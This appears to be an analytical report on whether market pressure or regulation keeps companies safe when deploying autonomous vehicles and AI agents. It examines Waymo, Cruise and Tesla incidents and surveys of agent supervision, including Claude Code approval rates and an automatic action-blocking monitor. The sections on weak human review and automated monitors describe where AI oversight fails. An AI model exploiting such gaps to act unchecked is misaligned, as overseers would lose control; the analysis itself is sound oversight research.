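The evidence that safety was the main cause of Uber's failure is weak. The unit lost nine months of testing and its Arizona programme because of the crash. But outside investors still valued it at billions of dollars a year later, and Uber sold it during a pandemic that had left the company desperate to cut its losses. The unit had also been through an expensive lawsuit with Waymo over trade secrets, which Uber settled a few weeks before Herzberg's death. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that safety was "a factor" in Uber's failure, and the evidence supports little more than that.

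The case is much stronger for Cruise, but there the punishment came mainly from the state:

| | Customers | Investors | Regulators and courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, after the 2018 death | Could not choose, as the car was still a test vehicle | Put in $1 billion a year later | Arizona suspended testing; a court convicted the operator |
| Cruise, after the 2023 collision | Lost access once the cars stopped | GM kept funding it for 14 months, then withdrew | California suspended its permits; three agencies imposed penalties |
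| Tesla, since 2025 | Have kept riding | Have kept its valuation high | A jury awarded $243 million; NHTSA opened investigations |

California stopped Cruise's driverless service within about three weeks, before anyone could learn whether riders would have left on their own, so the company's failure did not depend on losing customers. Cruise also stopped its cars in other states, which is some evidence that it feared for its reputation too. But it did so two days after losing its permits, and it had kept operating for the three weeks before.

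This makes it hard to accept that regulation played only a small part. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that losing its permit was a big reason Cruise fell behind, and that the threat of revocation kept companies in check. Regulators wrote few detailed rules and seldom intervened, but their effect on Cruise was decisive. In the review rule, the company's share of the harm, s, was far higher because it could lose its permit than it would have been with only fines and compensation. The comparison supports the view that market incentives work well when a regulator can close a business. It offers little evidence about industries such as customer service or accounting, where a company needs no permit to use an AI agent.

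California's action punished Cruise's dishonesty as well as the accident. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it might have kept its permits or lost them for a shorter time. Other companies could conclude that they should tell regulators everything, or that they should operate where regulators have less power to ask. UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* notes that most of Tesla's robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still has to keep a safety driver at the wheel.

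### What Tesla's expansion implies

At the end of 2025, the stock market valued Tesla at well over $1 trillion, more than any other carmaker, even though it had lost the Autopilot case and was withholding its accounts of robotaxi crashes. Its robotaxi service began with 10 to 12 cars and had more than 1,300 by December 2026. Tesla claims 10 million miles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, but does not make clear whether they include supervised driving and tests.

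A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor can treat Tesla as a counterexample. Of the three less cautious companies, only Tesla was still building a robotaxi business of its own when they wrote, and neither investors nor riders have punished it much for its approach. Investors care about future profits, and a company that removes its monitors early may win cities before its rivals arrive. Victims' families and juries impose some costs, but these come years later and are small compared with the potential profits. On this view, Uber and Cruise failed because their owners lost patience, and a company with enough shareholder support can survive similar behaviour.

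Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that Tesla's valuation also reflects its cars, batteries and plans for humanoid robots, and that whatever part depends on robotaxis is a bet that they will become safe enough to run everywhere, not a reward for running unsafe ones. Tesla was also more cautious in Austin than its reputation suggests. It kept safety monitors in the cars for about seven months, started with a handful of vehicles and stayed off highways. It remains far behind Waymo, which had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026. Waymo's lead is what one would expect if safety limits how fast a robotaxi company can grow.

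The second view fits the facts slightly better for now. No driverless Tesla is known to have seriously hurt anyone, so riders and investors have had little reason to leave. The valuation is weak evidence either way. A better test would be a serious injury caused by a driverless Tesla in Texas. If riders and investors then left before any regulator acted, that would be the clearest support so far for the claim that the market enforces safety. If Tesla instead overtook Waymo while injuring more people per mile on similar roads, the claim would fail in the industry that Narayanan and Kapoor chose to illustrate it.

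## Waymo's safety record and its clashes with regulators

Waymo is the self-driving industry's strongest example of a careful company that succeeded, so its record can help show what keeps such a company careful. On ordinary streets, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. But in 2025 and 2026 they drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and the company and local officials disagreed about when the cars should stop running.

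### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts its crashes in rider-only miles, which its cars drive with no human driver or monitor on board. It compares them with a benchmark, meaning the crashes that average local drivers would have over the same distance. Waymo works out the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police records from the counties where it operates and counts the passenger vehicles in crashes.
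2. It divides that count by the miles people drive there, leaving out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because denser districts tend to have more crashes per mile.
4. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that it has to file with NHTSA.

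The first step counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the human rate for vehicles. In the United States, that is about one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles, compared with one crash every 540,000 miles. EVXL's estimate that Tesla's early robotaxis crashed nearly nine times as often as people seems to use the rate for crashes. Using the rate for vehicles would reduce the estimate to about five times.

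By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million rider-only miles. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark, and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo has since extended the figures to the end of June, when the total was 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the first two rows below are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

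| Type of crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury in a crash at an intersection between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash between vehicles | 169 | 88 | −48% |

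Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. That probably explains part of the smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes, since careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck may have helped. But even if Waymo's true average over this distance were nine, the top of the 95% confidence interval, it would still be about 85% below the benchmark. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only after it has a police report, so a recent serious crash could be missing. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

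The benchmark is also undemanding in some respects. Average drivers include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and there are no public data comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers or with human taxi drivers. The benchmark isn't adjusted for the time of day. Including old cars gives Waymo little advantage, though. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

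Peer reviewers have examined only about a fifth of the miles in this record. Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo researchers, published a study of the first 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The later figures are company updates that use the same method. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a crash rate in Phoenix 76% below that of human drivers. The institute warned that differences in reporting rules make such comparisons difficult.

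All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries on surface streets. But we can learn little from it about the two faults that brought Waymo into conflict with officials, because the figures exclude freeways, where the company says it has driven too little for a comparison, and don't count cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### The school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo also designs its cars not to block buses. In September 2025 it updated the software on most of its fleet, changing how the cars predict other road users' movements. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while children could still be crossing.

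NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what followed. The company's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers traced the cause in October. By then a television station in Atlanta had shown a Waymo driving around a school bus, and NHTSA had opened an investigation. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular software release. The correction reached every car between 5 and 17 November.

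The school district in Austin, Texas, did not trust the correction. It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. On 20 November, it asked Waymo to stop running in the district from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025).

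Waymo refused. In *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, Wilkins quotes the district's police chief as saying the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the new software had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses.

Waymo's refusal has a reasonable defence. In Austin, its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers, so a pause that shifted a million miles of travel to human drivers might have caused two or three more injury crashes. But those rates are averages for all kinds of driving, and the district was worried about one situation in which the cars had a known fault. Waymo also had a commercial reason to refuse, because the pause would have covered both rush hours.

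The district's doubts soon proved justified. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, after every car had the correction. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had written to ask whether the company had stopped operating during the requested hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it eight days later, covering 3,067 vehicles.

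The cars already had the new software, so the recall did not change them. It mattered because Waymo had formally described a defect and a remedy, which meant NHTSA could later ask whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA did so in November 2026, when it opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

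Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Schools were closed for part of that period, but cameras on Austin's school buses record passing cars and would probably have caught any large number of violations. If the problem did end in March, Waymo took about four months longer to solve it than it had claimed.

### The freeway closures

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first reported problems with construction zones came the following spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which again gives the company's account, describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' response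 to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one incident that month, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

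Waymo imposed the May pause itself. Its Field Safety Committee met on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incidents, and restricted freeway driving until the company could find and fix the causes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the pause as one of the company's "proactive decisions".

California may have acted as well. In November, its Department of Motor Vehicles mentioned "a prior restriction", which followed the incidents in May, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*. The department did not make clear whether it meant Waymo's own pause or a separate order. Waymo's prompt decision to pause is well documented.

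The Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and every driverless car had the new software by the end of the month. The update recognises construction zones more reliably and slows a car that may have entered one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and public freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. In September, it extended freeway service to Austin.

The remedy was not enough. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo spread widely online.

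California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. State regulators said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The ban covers tests as well as paid rides and will last until Waymo shows regulators that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, including those outside California. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

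Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported at the end of the month that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. It is unclear whether California had lifted the freeway ban by December.

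Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, and Waymo says none of its cars hit anything there. But 13 events in the spring and three more cars in November are too few to show that the risk was small. Workers in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it, and a single collision at freeway speed could kill several people.

### California's new powers

California chose a narrower penalty for Waymo than for Cruise, which lost its permission to run any driverless cars in the state. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit, so the company could keep running on surface streets, where it has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone.

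Such restrictions are part of state rules introduced in April 2026. An emergency official can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, for instance around a fire, and any cars already inside must leave. A company whose cars ignore the order may face a permit restriction or suspension, according to a state announcement that Sierra Daily News reprinted. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* adds that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, or serious ones within 24.

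The rules also require a manufacturer of ordinary cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

California has some precedent for partial penalties. A California Assembly paper says the department suspended the permit of another company, Pony.ai, after one of its cars hit barriers in the road. The department had returned the permit by late 2022, on condition that a safety driver was in the car.

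A narrow restriction suits a company with Waymo's record. If California could only have suspended the whole service, it would have had to choose between tolerating the freeway incidents and removing cars that appear to prevent injuries on city streets, and a company might reasonably expect officials to hesitate. A freeway ban hurts Waymo much less than a full suspension would, but it is a more credible threat because officials can impose it sooner and with fewer misgivings.

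### The people who answer the car's questions

Remote assistance is the main form of human control over a Waymo while it is carrying passengers. When the software can't interpret a situation, it sends a question to a worker in an office, who can look at the scene and reply. The software still does the driving. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, this is escalation. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance programme follows the industry's best practices.

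A case in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how referring a decision to a human can fail. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo came towards a school bus that was picking up students. The car stopped, as the law requires, and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past the bus.

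Here the software behaved correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker made the mistake. One person's answer was enough to release the car, even though waiting unnecessarily would only have delayed an empty car, while moving too early could have injured a child. A second opinion, or a rule that the car waits whenever the software suspects an active school bus, would have added protection with little downside.

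Human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four while the Waymo was waiting and another that followed the Waymo past it. Waymo's Safety Board had considered how often people pass school buses illegally when it discussed the December recall. That comparison is fair only up to a point, because one careless driver endangers the children at the stops she passes, while a fault in Waymo's software or a poorly designed procedure for its remote staff can affect thousands of cars at once.

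Escalation also depends on the software detecting a problem. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't request help with it before driving in. Waymo partly addressed this in June by giving remote staff more ability to help a car that had already entered a zone. This may shorten the danger to workers but can't prevent it.

Remote staff also have duties after an accident. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child near a school while braking from 17 mph, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. California's 30-second deadline for answering emergency crews should make it harder for a company to save money by employing too few remote workers. The April rules also set standards for these workers.

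### How far Waymo corrected itself

Much of this history supports the view that Waymo is a safe company that corrects its own mistakes. Waymo found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, and it finished installing a correction three days before the date of Austin's letter. It stopped freeway rides the day after the May incidents, at some cost to its business, and in November it went further than California required. It also recalled cars for faults that had hurt nobody, including about 3,800 in May because some had driven onto flooded roads.

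It is hard to tell how much of this caution came from the market. NHTSA was already investigating the school bus incidents when Waymo decided to correct the software, and California could have revoked its permits at any time. Customers put little visible pressure on the company. Waymo reported about 500,000 rides a week in May 2026 and "over half a million" in November, after months of bad publicity. Those figures are too rough to rule out some lost business, but riders don't appear to have left in large numbers.

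There is also evidence that Waymo acted fully only under pressure. It would not suspend service around Austin's schools, and it decided on the December recall after a federal official asked about one. Its responses in May and November are stronger evidence. Waymo took one day to stop its freeway service in May, but in November it suspended rides six days after its cars entered another closed section of freeway, on the same day California banned them.

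Still, Waymo has sometimes acted without being ordered to. Nobody ordered the new school-bus software or, as far as is known, the May pause, and the school-bus citations seem to have stopped without an order. The ban did not produce a full correction, because the freeway remedy was still unfinished afterwards.

Waymo was usually quick to look for a cause, but it was worse at judging whether it had found every cause. It declared the school-bus problem solved in November 2025 and returned to freeways in the summer of 2026, and later violations proved it wrong both times. Some of these violations had causes that the original correction could not have covered, such as the remote worker's wrong answer in January. The company's engineers may have sincerely believed that the cars were ready.

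Outsiders supplied much of the evidence of problems with Waymo's cars. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, and the school district, which earned nothing from robotaxis, counted them. Police encountered the cars on the freeway, and video of the encounter made it hard to dismiss. Most organisations that deploy AI agents have no such outside witnesses. A customer may notice that an agent has wrongly changed their account, but nobody outside the company counts how often this happens.

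Waymo also has stronger reasons to be careful than most companies. Alphabet can afford to pay for almost any crash, and Cruise's closure showed how much a robotaxi company can lose after one serious injury. If Waymo still overestimated how well its fixes worked, a smaller firm whose mistakes are harder to see will probably do so more often. Under the November ban, Waymo must now convince the Department of Motor Vehicles that its cars are ready for California's freeways, a decision it could previously make alone.

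## What organisations say and do about supervising AI agents

Most of the evidence on how companies supervise AI agents in offices comes from surveys of managers, usually sponsored by firms that sell AI or advice on governing it. These companies publish nothing comparable to the crash reports that robotaxi operators have to file. A few studies look instead at what people do, mainly in software development, where the tools keep detailed logs.

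### What managers report

In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 41% of leaders whose organisations already use agents said they let agents make or approve material business decisions (*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings*, 2026). For example, 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. In the past year, 99% of the organisations had dealt with an agent issue or near miss, but only 6% could monitor agents, detect errors and recover from them across most or all of the agents they used.

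Managers described similar freedom in a survey for the technology consultancy Avanade. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, between 54% and 59%, depending on the kind of AI, said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. A survey about company IT operations seems to conflict with this. In Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, 77% said their organisation hesitates to let AI make operational decisions without a person's approval.

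Market Business News reports that 80% of the executives in an IBM survey said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Of those, 40% said their organisation had changed its AI policy in response, which is about a third of everyone surveyed.

| Survey | Who answered | What the headline figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| EY, July–August 2026 | 1,754 leaders in 25 countries, all with some responsibility for AI | 99% with an issue: includes wrong actions that a control blocked in time |
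| IBM, September 2026 | 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf | 80% with an incident: includes data leaks and security breaches |
| IT operations, published October 2026 | Business leaders, IT leaders and technical specialists | 77% who hesitate: includes any that go ahead anyway |
| Avanade, published November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | 54–59% without routine review: includes forecasting tools and scripted automation |

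EY, IBM and Avanade all sell services to companies worried about AI. Help Net Security doesn't name the sponsor of the IT operations survey or say how many people took part.

EY's 99% is less alarming than it looks because EY didn't measure severity, so an agent that tried to order the wrong number of chairs counts the same as one that paid a fraudster. Companies that watch their agents closely will also notice more near misses. HeadTopics' *AI 에이전트 도입 기업 53% '중대 사고' 경험...통제 체계 부족 우려*, a Korean summary of Axios' coverage, gives 53% as the share of companies that had a serious incident, which is hard to reconcile with EY's own statement about severity.

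The Avanade figures cover several technologies, including robotic process automation, which repeats a fixed sequence of steps in other software. Companies buy such tools so that nobody has to watch them. The answers hardly differed between technologies, so managers may have given a general impression instead of describing the rules for each system.

The priorities executives report depend heavily on the options a survey gives them. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) polled 500 American technology executives and found that 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI. That wording favours speed, because few executives would choose to vet anything exhaustively. In the Avanade survey, 45% put strong governance and responsible use among their highest priorities, and 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible.

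### Wanting approval and granting autonomy

The IT operations survey doesn't contradict the others, because a company can hesitate to let AI act alone and then do it anyway. A company might also let an agent renew software licences by itself but require a person's approval before the agent changes a server, and could then truthfully give the more cautious answer in one survey and the more permissive one in another.

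Answers also vary by respondents' roles. In the IT operations survey, the specialists who run the systems favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did, and were less confident that their company governed AI well. EY surveyed only senior leaders, who may not know how often staff override an agent or approve its work without reading it.

Most managers want control of AI to be both stronger and faster. In the Avanade survey, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. Of the second group, 91% also wanted the process to be more effective, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. This makes sense if the existing process is slow and catches few problems. Under the review rule for a single company, these managers want a lower cost of review and a higher catch rate,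 and they may not mind whether a person or a program does the reviewing.

Slow approval of AI tools can weaken an organisation's control over their use. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* describes a survey by OneTrust, which sells AI governance software. A third of respondents said employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones weren't available quickly enough. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company told the Avanade researchers they had uploaded company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk. A company that reviews every official project may still be unaware of such uses.

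The OneTrust results also show some companies encouraging the use of agents before their controls are ready. While 47% of respondents said their organisation encouraged agents with defined controls in place, 40% said it encouraged them while controls were still being developed. Yet 96% said governance or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI project, most often one involving agents.

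Trust is an unreliable guide to how much companies delegate. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers said agents played some part in decisions at their organisations, but only 66% said they trusted agentic AI. For payments, trust seems to exceed delegation among EY's respondents. About 34% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, whereas 21% let agents initiate them. Playing a part in decisions could mean only sorting invoices for a clerk, which requires much less trust than paying them.

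### Stronger controls and more delegation

EY found that organisations with better controls gave their agents more freedom. Among the 6% that could monitor, detect and recover, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. The 6% were also more likely to name time or cost savings among the most valuable results of using agents (64% compared with 39%).

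One interpretation of the results is that good monitoring makes it safe to stop approving every action. A finance director who can see an agent's payments as they happen and reverse a wrong one has less need to approve each payment beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to replace prior approval with monitoring in this way. If control does produce the savings, companies also have a commercial reason to invest in it.

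EY warns that its comparison shows correlation, not causation. The 6% is only about 105 organisations, though a gap of 21 points is too large to be due to chance alone. These organisations may be better run, with cleaner data and more skilled staff. Some may have delegated first and built their controls after something went wrong. The same executives rated their controls, trust and savings, so an optimistic executive would tend to rate all three highly.

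Among organisations that reported at least one wrong action by an agent, 77% of those with the full set of controls said they stopped all of them before they took effect, compared with 62% of the others. EY didn't check any of these claims. An organisation with poor monitoring may have missed some errors, which would make its record look better than it was.

Few organisations fit this favourable pattern. Since 41% let agents make material decisions and only 6% have all three capabilities, at least 35% delegate such decisions without having all three across most of their agents. Some of them may have good controls on the agents that make those decisions, but EY's figures can't show how many.

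### How engineers limit their agents

Engineers can say more precisely than executives what an agent is allowed to do. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

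Most of the agents described in the interviews also followed a fixed plan. One prepared requests for medical insurance approval by checking a patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment was necessary and then identifying risks, always in that order. Another investigated faults in computer systems but could only write reports for engineers. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

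Some teams had already replaced full review with the kind of sampling that the review rule favours. A second AI model scored each output, and experts reviewed the low-scoring ones. They also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones, which could reveal mistakes the second model had missed.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor more directly than the executive surveys do. When Pan and colleagues asked builders about the biggest challenge in development, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The teams restricted their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable, and a restricted agent was more useful to them than one that often failed.

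But if unreliability is the reason for the restrictions, companies may relax them as agents improve. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, but they collected data only once, so they can't show whether it will. They recruited many participants through their own professional networks. The sample probably leaves out teams whose agents had failed or whose employers wouldn't let them talk. Technology companies also helped fund the research.

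### What users of Claude Code approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings, so Anthropic's logs show how people use a human-in-the-loop system when they can turn off the approval step.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

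Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision. Users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. Users also interrupted for several reasons, including to supply missing context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

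Experience may not explain the whole change in approvals either. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. This is an upper bound, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly labelled them as having human involvement, but customers may also review work later in ways that Anthropic can't see. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks, at 67% compared with 87% on the simplest ones. This would be a concern if complex tasks carried more risk, but Anthropic judged most of the actions low-risk and only 0.8% irreversible.

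Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by the summer, users were approving 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. A perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless. But Anthropic suspects that users approved requests out of habit, and in its experiment paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands it showed them.

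Users were much more demanding when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work, and rejected 39% of plans. A plan can save or waste hours, and a user doesn't need to understand every command to see that the agent has misunderstood the job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 sessions, likewise found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from people who knew the subject well led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices.

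In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the permission requests with an automatic check. In auto mode, a second AI system examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans, while companies on enterprise plans had to opt in for the time being. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

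Anthropic defends the change with records of real use. It found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It says customers on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

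This episode makes the demand for control harder to measure, because many people keep a product's default settings. A developer that changes the default can remove human approval from work at thousands of companies, even if none of their managers has decided that approval is no longer necessary.

### Code review at one software company

Software teams normally submit each set of changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

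The company reached the target after ten months, and review changed along the way:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |

About half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment, both before and after, so the decline in human reviews was almost entirely in those with comments. Silent approvals rose from 56% to about 69% of human reviews. Good code may need no comment, so a silent approval isn't always rubber-stamping, but code is unlikely to have improved enough to explain the rise while each reviewer's workload was doubling.

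The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Most companies would struggle to notice the rise in unreviewed pull requests if they measured only how much reviewing their staff did.

Lack of time seems to explain the pattern better than growing trust in AI. If reviewers had skipped AI-written code because they trusted it, they would have reviewed it less often than other code. But when He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, when the changes become part of the program. Late in the study, the company began to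 let some changes through on automatic approval. Its target also rewarded merging pull requests, which careful reviews delayed.

The company saw no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Dropping the missing reviews was sensible if they would have caught little, but He and colleagues didn't measure outages or security flaws, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. A company that can't yet see these problems has no financial reason to hire more reviewers.

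This evidence comes from one company that was enthusiastic about AI and had unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience may be extreme. It is still the best record of how supervision changed inside an organisation, because He and colleagues used the company's own logs and had data from before most developers used AI.

### Trust, workload and the demand for control

Demand for approving every action falls as people get used to an agent, and some companies plan for this. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, explained its policy in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*: "As we trust the system more, we want to delegate more". Cognizant's agents can still refer an unusual transaction to a person, although in some cases another agent decides when that is necessary.

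Trust isn't the only reason companies review their agents' work less, and the reason affects what happens after a serious error. A company that stopped reviewing because it trusted its agent can start again once that trust has gone, but one whose output has tripled may no longer have enough people to check the work. Fatigue is another reason. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were driving its engineers to switch the checks off completely, so an automatic check was probably an improvement on the supervision it actually had.

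People seem to keep some interest in controlling AI agents. Claude Code's users still reject plans and interrupt work, and 98% of OneTrust's respondents intend to spend more on technology for governing AI. No study has yet followed the same companies long enough to show whether that interest lasts once agents rarely make visible mistakes.

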